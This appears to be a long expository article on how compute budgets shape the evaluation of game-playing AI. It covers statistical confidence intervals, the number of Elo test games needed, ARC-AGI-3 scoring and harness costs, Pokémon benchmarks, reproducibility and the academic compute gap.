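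The other tool, the stratified bootstrap, estimates how much the IQM would change if the team trained everything again. Suppose an agent has three runs on each of 26 games. For each game, the program randomly draws three scores from that game's three, allowing repeats, so 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 might become 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. It then calculates the IQM of all 78 drawn scores, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting IQMs is the 95% confidence interval.

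The bootstrap only resamples scores the team already has. If one run in ten fails completely, three runs will often contain no failure, and no resample of them will either. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap confidence intervals were too narrow with 3 runs but reasonably accurate with 10.

Jordan and colleagues set a much higher minimum of 100 runs. They tested eight algorithms on 14 small, classic problems, using about 334,000 runs for each pairing of algorithm and problem to establish the true scores. Their minimum is higher partly because their test was stricter, requiring the intervals for all the algorithms to be right at the same time. They also used different benchmarks and averaged scores differently, so neither minimum applies everywhere.

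Intervals can also be narrow by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe robot control, researchers trained agents 20 times on each of eight tasks. Intervals from five runs were on average about a quarter as wide as those from two. But on two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

### How far practice has changed

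Researchers have adopted the statistical tools more readily than the extra runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches that a result from one seed is only anecdotal evidence, and that bootstrap intervals are often the safer choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 50,000 bootstrap samples to compute its Atari intervals, but only three runs per game.

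Some comparisons also give the new method more runs than its rivals. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024) compares 20 runs of its own method with three runs of each of two competing methods. Its results also show that the IQM can leave out a method's best results. The new method beat one competitor on the mean and median but was slightly behind on the IQM, which left out the harder task where it did best.

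Jordan and colleagues calculate that reliable intervals would take 20 to 50 times as much compute as the usual handful of runs. They doubt that researchers will ever use that much, and suggest putting more effort into experiments that explain why a method works. Of 144 experimental reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and 35% included such experiments.

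### How many test games an Elo difference needs

In two-player games, measuring the finished player's strength also takes compute. A lead of 10 Elo gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−10/400)) = 0.514. Without draws, each game counts as 0 or 1, so a single result has a standard deviation of about 0.5 and the average of n games has a standard error of 0.5/√n. To distinguish 0.514 from 0.5 at 95% confidence, 1.96 standard errors must be no larger than the difference of 0.0144, which takes about 4,600 games.

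| Lead in Elo | Expected score | Games, no draws | Games, 60% draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.507 | 18,500 | 7,400 |
| 10 | 0.514 | 4,600 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 0.529 | 1,160 | 460 |
| 50 | 0.571 | 184 | 71 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of games needed. Draws reduce that number, because a result of one half is close to the average and adds little noise. If the true lead is exactly 10 points, half of all 4,600-game matches will measure a smaller lead and fail to separate it from zero. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,500 games.

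Braun's final ratings come from matches of 100 games, so each is uncertain by about 50 Elo either way. They are precise enough to show the effect of a tenfold increase in search, but most design choices have much smaller effects. Braun tested a rule that stopped a search early once more simulations seemed unlikely to help. Two versions of the rule differed from the normal search by 1.7 and 4.2 Elo, with standard errors of about 10, so either version could have been 15 Elo better or worse. Braun estimated that the time saved was worth about one Elo over three hours of training. Detecting a one-Elo difference would take about 460,000 games, assuming no draws.

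When the thinking time per move is long, test games can use a noticeable share of a project's compute. Braun's network drew 56% of its games in its strongest match, and at that draw rate it takes about 2,000 games to detect a lead of 10 points. If each side makes 50 moves a game and the network thinks for 3.5 seconds a move, its moves alone take about 100 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for training.

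### Five games instead of 57

On Atari, the largest saving comes from training on fewer games. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023), in *Atari-5*, looked for a small group of games that predicts an agent's median score on all 57. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and tried every group of five from 56 games, about 3.8 million in all. For each group, they fitted a formula that predicts the median from a weighted sum of the logarithms of the five scores.

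The best group of five games was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. The median estimated from these games is generally within 10% of the true median and takes less than a tenth of the compute. This works because scores in many Atari games rise and fall together. Zaxxon alone predicts the median better than the seven games used in an early DQN paper.

A 10% error is about as large as the 11% gap in the dispute over DrQ, so Atari-5 can reveal a big improvement but can't settle a close comparison. Aitchison and colleagues prove that no smaller group of games can preserve every ranking, because two agents may be equal on the five games while one is better on a sixth. Games that demand difficult exploration were poor predictors, so an agent that makes progress only on those might show no gain on Atari-5. The accuracy figure may also be slightly optimistic, because choosing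 the best of 3.8 million groups favors lucky ones, just as choosing the best of 100 settings does.

*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses only these five games for its Atari tests, with five runs of 10 million steps each.

Choosing games without such a method is riskier. Omi and colleagues drew random groups from their 57 robot-control and navigation datasets and checked which algorithm came first. The winner differed from the full benchmark's winner about 25% of the time with 10 datasets and 15% of the time with 20. For each of three algorithms, they also found a group of 10 or 12 datasets on which it came first.

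### Choosing which matches to play

A test can also use fewer games by playing most of them between agents whose relative strength is still uncertain. If agent A has won all 20 of its games against B, we would learn almost nothing from another 20, while a pair at 11–9 needs many more.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this automatically. In each round, a program chooses a game and two agents, sees their scores and updates its ranking of all the agents. A good program gets close to the true ranking after few rounds. Ordinary Elo ratings with randomly chosen games and pairs were a reliable baseline. On real results from Atari agents, a newer method called Soft Condorcet Optimization did significantly better. It treats each comparison as a vote and looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. When the rankings in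 individual games differed a lot from the overall ranking, picking games that represented the different rankings in proportion also helped.

*Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the best agent for each of many games. The method estimates a range for each agent's win rate in each game, then runs the trial that could most reduce the wins lost by picking the wrong agent. If several agents always win a game, it stops testing that game because any of them will do, whereas an older method, GapE, keeps comparing them to find a single best one. On two large collections of arcade and board games, the new method chose better agents than earlier methods did with the same number of trials.

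These methods reduce the number of test games needed, but every agent still has to be trained first. They help most when there are many agents or games to choose from. A developer like Braun, who wants to know whether one small change made a chess program 10 points stronger, has only one pair of players to test and still needs thousands of games.

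## Language models in unfamiliar games: few actions, large bills

AlphaZero trained on 21 million games and DeepNash on 5.5 billion, but a large language model, a neural network trained mainly to predict text, can attempt a game it has never seen. It tries something, writes down what happened, guesses at a rule and tries again. Sometimes it works out the whole game in a few hundred actions. That is very little experience by Atari standards, but each action can take pages of reasoning, which cost money to generate.

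### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, clicks on individual cells. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each action, so quick reflexes don't help.

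Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that random play sometimes solves, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic expectations that people share, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

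The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its competition. The public games are easier, and the foundation doesn't accept scores on them as a measure of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves.

### Scoring a level and a game

The benchmark measures action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs relative to a human reference. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning and running code are free. For each level the agent completes:

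level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)², up to 1.15

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the level score is its square, 0.25. The designers thought a score of 0.5 would be too generous. Squaring also makes brute force nearly worthless, because an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores only 0.01.

The cap stops one lucky shortcut from lifting the average for a whole game. An agent reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The paper's formula also squares the cap, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give a maximum of 115%.

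The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. Here is an invented game with six levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 (capped) | 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 5 | 5.00 |
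| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The agent earns 11.61 points out of 21, or 55%. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of completed levels, which here is 15/21, or 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The score therefore combines completion and efficiency. An agent that scores 64% might have finished every level using 25% more actions than the baseline, or it might have matched the baseline on levels worth 64% of the weight and failed the rest.

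To limit the cost of testing, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a level would have earned less than 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a stopped agent also scores zero on every later level. An agent that needed six times the baseline on level 1 of a six-level game and then matched the baseline on the other five would score 95% without the limit and zero with it.

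### Which people set the baseline

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public at a center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, with no instructions and a soft limit of 20 minutes.

At launch, the baseline for a level was the action count of the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for abandoning that rule. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player could know it, so a very good result partly reflected luck. Level scores were also capped at 100% at the time, so a player who missed the baseline on one level finished below 100% overall, even after beating it easily on every other level.

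ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%. When the number of finishers is even, it uses the slower of the two middle players. Suppose four people finish a level in 10, 12, 20 and 30 actions, and an agent takes 20. The agent scores 36% under the old rule, where the baseline is 12, and 100% under the new one, where it is 20. Across the benchmark, the two changes raised the scores of both people and AI by only about half a percentage point.

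The new baseline is still the median of the finishers, and many people didn't finish. Of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only two of twelve solved sp80. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. The baselines for late levels, which carry the most weight, come only from players good enough to reach them. An agent that scores 100% is therefore doing much better than a typical person who tries these games.

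In another respect the baseline may be lenient. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving actions, and they were under time pressure, so they had good reason to try moves quickly instead of thinking them through. The models' instructions don't mention saving actions either, but a model can reason before each move for as long as its settings allow.

### From under 1% to almost 100%

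At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that completes only the first level of a six-level game, at the human baseline, earns 1/21 of that game's points, or 4.8%. If it did that in about one game out of ten and failed everything else, it would score 0.50%.

The next models did little better. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and both models scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

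Then, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows a language model the game, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The scores of newer models in the table below are from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

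| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon is 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness and 2.5 points behind in the other.

At its highest reasoning setting in the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Most of that lead does not raise its score, because the score is capped once a system uses 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

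ARC Prize found that once a model has learned the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. This pattern was almost binary, so a middling score probably comes mostly from levels that the model never finished. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need far more actions than people.

### What the harness keeps and what it discards

In the standard harness, a model chooses which notes to carry forward and has to work from those. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the older parts of long conversations.

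OpenAI had shown how much this matters in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on puzzle games. It found two causes, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to make sense of the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early discoveries.

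With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so it scored about 17 times as many points per token. In the game cd82, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past level 1, but Sol finished all six levels in OpenAI's harness, as had eight of eleven people.

ARC Prize had originally refused to put results from special harnesses on its official leaderboard. In early tests on a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that its developers had built around a few public games. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that when people who know the games design a harness, the scores partly measure those people's intelligence.

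The provider's harness differs because keeping a model's reasoning is a general feature, not one specific to puzzle games. ARC Prize now reports both results. The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, and the provider's is better for finding out what results a customer would get by using the model properly.

Self-reported scores on the public games need more careful reading. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against the game so far and use it to plan. Schema reached 99% with Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a game scored below 80 on the first run, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. Keeping the better of two runs raises the average score even if the second setup is no better than the first, just as trying more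 settings and keeping the best does in training.

### More reasoning, smaller bills

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

The table rounds costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
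| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning effort usually costs more per action, but it can lower the total bill. In the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the bill by 46%. In the provider's harness, the cost fell at every step up in effort. This is probably because the model rereads its notes and the current state of the game for every action, so a model that wanders around without working out the game until it hits the action limit runs up a large bill. The low setting in the standard harness is an exception, with half the score that Astra got with no reasoning.

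On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the provider's harness used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost for this kind of comparison, but according to its notes it includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all twelve of Astra's runs cost more.

### What a person costs

ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game solved. At about nine games per session, that is $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The launch paper reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people, which suggests about six games per person, or about $19 per attempted game on the same basis.

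Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game. That is 18 to 27 times the cost of a person's attempt, but Astra solved nearly every game and people often failed. If people succeed 42% of the time, as they did on the public games, each game they solve costs $35 to $51 in fees and bonuses, which makes Astra about seven to ten times as expensive. The semi-private games are harder, so people would probably cost more per solved game there. On the other hand, the fee of $115 for 90 minutes is $77 an hour, and many people would do the work for less.

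ARC Prize also calculates the cost of the energy a participant's brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game, about one five-hundred-thousandth of what Astra cost.

The ratio is not very meaningful, because it compares the cost of a brain's energy, priced as electricity, with a retail price that also covers chips, buildings and staff. A fair energy comparison would use the electricity that Astra's servers consumed, and a fair price comparison would use the person's wages.

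### Nine hours on one graphics card

The ARC Prize competition limits compute and cuts entries off from the internet, so they can't call a commercial model like Astra. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran for nine hours on a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition in December with 72.56%. The two scores may come from different sets of hidden games.

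Even at the $2.74 an hour that an H100 cost in October 2026, nine hours would come to about $25, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% cost. (The June 2026 version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentions a limit of $50 for 120 tasks, but that probably applied to an earlier benchmark, since the ARC-AGI-3 competition has 55 games.)

The comparison favors the competition entries in two ways. Their developers designed them for this kind of game, while ARC Prize's testers did not specially prepare Astra. The nine hours also exclude the work done beforehand. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters on one card, Frieder removed parts of it, stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter and retrained it to recover the lost quality. He also trained a small helper model to speed up the main model's text generation, and one version of the main model learned from recordings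 of earlier play.

Earlier entries suggest that elaborate harnesses don't always improve results. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-year award to Tufa Labs for The Duck, in which a small open model with 27 billion parameters played by writing and running Python code. The team found that hand-built tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed entry had several optional extras, and its best run had all of them turned off.

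### Whether this is sample efficiency

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the people in the baseline, so it was more sample-efficient by the usual definition. That definition leaves out two things that are important here.

One is practice outside the game. In a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat, modeled the guards' patrols and compared its predictions with what it saw. It could then test a plan in its own copy of the game before making a move. SimPLe similarly practiced in its own model of an Atari game, and those simulated steps didn't count as experience either.

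The other is everything the model learned before the game began. Its developers trained it on an enormous amount of text and code, and outsiders can't see how much of that involved puzzles or games. New games stop a model from memorizing solutions, but a lab could still generate thousands of similar games and train on those. The designers believe that something like this, deliberate or not, affected the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles. While solving one of them, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colors without being told which went with which. A model that has practiced on similar games in training needs fewer actions in the test, and the score counts only the actions in the test.

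People also bring prior learning to new games. A 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours, about half as long as Agent57 played its hardest Atari game, and can draw on all of that experience.

Tufa Labs also built the winner of a 2025 trial competition on ARC-AGI-3, a small network that started with less knowledge. It learned which actions would change the screen, then explored as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

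Counting all of Astra's training toward its results on 55 puzzle games would be unreasonable, because the same model also writes code and proves theorems. We can leave the training out if we want to know how quickly the finished model learns something new, but then its few hundred actions can't be compared with DQN's 50 million steps on an Atari game, because DQN also had to learn to see during those steps. ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with people, both of whom start with prior experience, and nobody has measured how much either has.

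### Hours, frames and badges in Pokémon

Prior knowledge is an even bigger problem in famous games. Pokémon is a long role-playing game in which the player explores, catches creatures and wins badges by beating rival trainers. Players have documented it for decades, so a language model's training data probably includes many guides to it. Several developers have used it to show what their models can do, but they report results in ways that are hard to compare.

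*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) cites 406.5 hours over two attempts for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to finish Pokémon, but it is unclear whether the hours cover both attempts. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the original game. *SpeedrunBench* itself counts frames of game time until the player wins the first badge in Pokémon Blue.

Hours and frames can measure the same run very differently. If a model thinks for 10 seconds before each button press, and each press takes half a second in the game, then 1,000 presses take almost three hours but advance the game by about eight minutes. A faster server would cut the hours without changing any moves. Button presses are a third measure, and they may not match the number of decisions the model makes, because some harnesses let it choose several presses at once.

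Fujinuma and colleagues removed some of these differences by running every model in the same harness and measuring each against the human record.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time at 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

All three models reached the badge, so they would score the same on a test that recorded only completion, even though Grok took three times as long as Opus. The models then got 200 rounds to improve a recording of Opus 5's run, but were still almost four times slower than the record.

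The same benchmark pairs some famous games with lesser-known ones of the same type to see how much familiarity helps. The models came closest to the human record in SuperTux, an open-source relative of Super Mario, where their best runs took 18% longer. Pokémon is far better documented, but the models did much worse at it, so familiarity can't be the main factor in these results. The length of the game probably matters more.

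*The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025) responds to the confusion by making Pokémon a shared benchmark with two tracks. In the Battling Track, agents fight competitive battles without seeing everything about the opponent, much as in Stratego. In the Speedrunning Track, they play through the role-playing game as fast as they can, which tests long-term planning. Speedrunning agents all play the same game to the same finish line, but two could finish in the same time with very different numbers of model calls, so a fair comparison also needs each agent's model, harness and cost.

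## Who can repeat a result, and why the size of the budget matters

Any comparison of game-playing systems relies on the published results being right. Other researchers can check them by repeating the work, but the compute they need grows with the original budget. *$100K or 100 Days* surveyed 50 AI researchers at 35 academic institutions in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Four GPUs running for a week provide 672 GPU-hours. Training ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, took 74 GPU-years, almost a thousand times as much.

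### Three ways to check a result

A researcher can rerun the original code, write a new program from the published description, or play against the finished player.

Rerunning the code shows whether the published program produces the published numbers. Running it with new random seeds also shows how much of the score was luck. But if the code contains a mistake, every rerun will repeat it.

Reimplementing the method in a new program can catch such mistakes, because a second team is unlikely to make the same ones. It also tests whether the description of the method includes everything that matters. But when the new program performs differently from the original, it is often hard to say why. For example, nobody has explained why Korkmaz's version of the DrQ baseline scored so much higher than the preprint's.

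Matches against the trained system measure only its strength. It could play excellently even if its developers misreported how they trained it.

| Check | Question it answers | What a thousandth of the original compute allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Does this program give these results? | The start of training, or a much smaller version |
| Reimplement the method | Does the method work as described? | The same, unless the new version is far more efficient |
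| Play the finished player | How strong is it? | Usually a full test |

Four V100s would need more than 18 years to repeat ELF's training. A 400-game match against ELF at nine seconds a move, like the one Wu played with KataGo, takes about 250 GPU-hours if games last 250 moves, so four GPUs could finish it in under three days. KataGo reached ELF's level from random play with far less compute, but it used a different training method, so its result doesn't show whether ELF's method works reliably.

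A rerun sometimes takes less compute than the original. Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, was originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. *$100K or 100 Days* estimates that four A100s could repeat the training in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, by using faster software and managing memory better. The estimate comes from timing a few training steps, not from a complete run. A nearly threefold saving is very useful to a group with about a third of the original compute, but not to one with a thousandth of it.

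### What developers can release

The most useful thing a developer can release is the network's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights can play against the network, vary its search budget, look for positions it misjudges or use it as an opponent for a new program. DeepNash's code no longer runs, so its games from 2022 and 2023 are the only evidence of its strength.

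Researchers who pay for access to a company's model can't get the model itself, which restricts what they can study, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). An outsider can pay to run GPT-6 Astra on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but can't repeat its official score, because ARC Prize doesn't release the games used for it.

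Game records are easier to publish and take almost no compute to check. All 20 games between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer are public, so anyone can confirm the result and look for mistakes on either side. The records can't show how Ataraxos would do against a different opponent.

With the first team's code, a second team does not have to repeat the search for settings. Simulators that run on GPUs also speed up the practice games. Koyamada (2024), in *Toward Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Massive Batching*, found that such simulators were at least 10 times as fast as existing CPU versions, even for games like chess and Go, whose complicated rules seemed a poor fit for GPUs. Atari benefits much less because, as Aitchison and colleagues point out, training the network takes far more compute than running the emulator.

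None of these releases shows whether training again would produce an equally strong player, which parts of the method mattered, or whether a smaller budget would have been enough. Someone has to train again to find out. For Dota 2, the best evidence that OpenAI Five's success wasn't a fluke is Rerun, which OpenAI trained itself.

### The gap between universities and companies

Of the 50 academic researchers in the 2024 survey, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090 gaming cards in a desktop computer. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack.

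The next table shows how long some training runs would take to repeat on four chips of the type the developers used, assuming the work splits perfectly across all four.

| Training run | Device-hours | Time on four chips |
|---|---|---|
| BBF, once on each of 26 Atari games | 130 (A100) | 1.4 days |
| Braun's chess network | 480 (RTX 4070 SUPER) | 5 days |
| Generals.io agent | 672 (H200) | 7 days |
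| Ataraxos | 3,072 (H100) | 32 days |
| KataGo | 12,300 (V100) | 4 months |
| ELF OpenGo | 648,000 (V100) | 18 years |

A university lab with recent chips could therefore reproduce some of the strongest recent game-playing systems, but only 10% of the researchers in the survey had access to H100s.

Companies dominate the largest projects. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. Atari research was similar. Aitchison and colleagues looked at 17 algorithms with published results on all 57 games, and only one came from outside Google or DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls unequal access to compute a main driver of the divide in AI research and development.

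Resources also differ a lot between universities. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of 57 US computing departments in which research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Public computing centers could narrow the gap, but from 2014 to 2023 the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of the computing time on the national systems. A newer program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for a center to run its permanent successor.

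### Rainbow on a small budget

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, worked out what the gap means for research on games. Rainbow is DQN with six improvements added, including the dueling network and distributional learning. Training it on one Atari game took about five days on a P100. With 57 games and five runs of each, a full study takes

57 × 5 × 5 = 1,425 GPU-days, or 34,200 GPU-hours

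before any tuning. Four P100s would need almost a year. A P100 cost about $6,000, which was about 19 months' pay at the average minimum wage in South America.

To learn what each of Rainbow's six improvements to DQN contributes, a team can add them to DQN one at a time and remove them from Rainbow one at a time. Including DQN and Rainbow themselves, that means training 14 agents, which takes about 479,000 GPU-hours.

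Obando-Ceron and Castro did this on much smaller problems. Four were classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the slowest took less than two hours on a CPU. The other five were MinAtar games, simplified Atari games on a 10×10 grid. Each MinAtar run took 12 to 14 hours on a P100. At 10 runs per game, testing one agent on MinAtar took about 650 GPU-hours, roughly a fiftieth of the compute for a full Atari study.

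The main conclusion held up on the small problems. Each improvement helped on some tasks and not on others, but the agent with all six was the best overall. The results for distributional learning differed from those on full Atari, where it had been valuable in the original Rainbow experiments. On the small problems, adding it to DQN sometimes made the agent worse, as in MinAtar's Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes made the agent better, as in Seaquest.

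The small experiments also showed that DQN can improve a lot with a different measure of the error in its estimates, which it learns by reducing. DQN usually uses the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squaring them would. Plain squared error worked much better on all nine small problems, and DQN with this one change sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent. Obando-Ceron and Castro then tested the change on 60 Atari games. Squared error clearly beat the original setup when they combined it with Adam, a newer rule for adjusting the network. With DQN's original rule, the Huber loss tended to do better, which explains why DQN's developers chose it.

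### The case for small experiments

Obando-Ceron and Castro argue that researchers should do more work on small problems and that reviewers should take it seriously. Their argument has four premises:

1. Cheap experiments can be repeated often enough to give reliable results.
2. More people can afford to run and check them.
3. Researchers can change one thing at a time and so find out what caused a result.
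4. What they learn also applies to larger problems.

The control tasks are good evidence for the first premise. With 10 runs per agent, the confidence intervals were too wide to support any conclusion, but they were much narrower with 100 runs, and the extra runs took little compute. Few labs could afford 100 runs per agent on Atari.

The second premise is clearly true of the computing cost, but a lab that can afford an experiment may still be unable to publish it. Obando-Ceron and Castro say that, in their experience, the major conferences rarely accept a new learning method without results on Atari or simulated robots. If so, a lab that can't afford those benchmarks is at a disadvantage however good its small experiments are.

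Work on modest hardware can still be influential. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences and estimated each paper's GPU capability as the number of GPUs times their peak speed. From 2020 to 2023, the top 20% of papers by capability had 84% to 90% of the total capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentile points in citation rank. The measure leaves out how long the GPUs ran, so two papers with equal capability could have used very different amounts of compute.

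An example from image recognition supports the third premise. *$100K or 100 Days* recounts that researchers first credited the success of CLIP, a 2021 model trained on images and their captions, to the way it learned to match the two. Controlled experiments three years later showed that this method mattered less than they had thought. If more groups had been able to afford such experiments, someone might have found this out sooner.

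The fourth premise is the weakest. The advantage of combining all six improvements carried over from small problems to Atari, as did the benefit of squared error, but the value of distributional learning didn't. Results didn't always carry over between the two sets of small problems either. A version of Rainbow with a newer form of distributional learning did worse than the original on the control tasks but better on every MinAtar game except Freeway.

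### Sutton's argument for compute

The best-known argument for methods that need a lot of compute is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Koyamada quotes its central claim, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, search and learning, which can use as much of it as is available, overtake systems with built-in knowledge in the long run. Researchers who build their own knowledge into a system usually get a quick improvement, but that improvement doesn't grow as computers get faster.

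Games provide some of the best evidence for this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching an enormous number of positions, and AlphaZero surpassed programs built with extensive human chess knowledge after learning only from its own games. Koyamada adds the example of AlexNet, which was trained on GPUs to recognize images and easily beat methods that relied on hand-designed features. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in the Generals.io agent, whose extra rewards for land and armies helped less as training went on.

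If Sutton is right, small experiments can mislead by favoring methods with built-in human knowledge, because a small budget gives the alternatives too little time to catch up. Atari results give some reason to worry about this, since learning curves can cross as budgets grow, and the best settings for a small budget mostly aren't the best for a large one.

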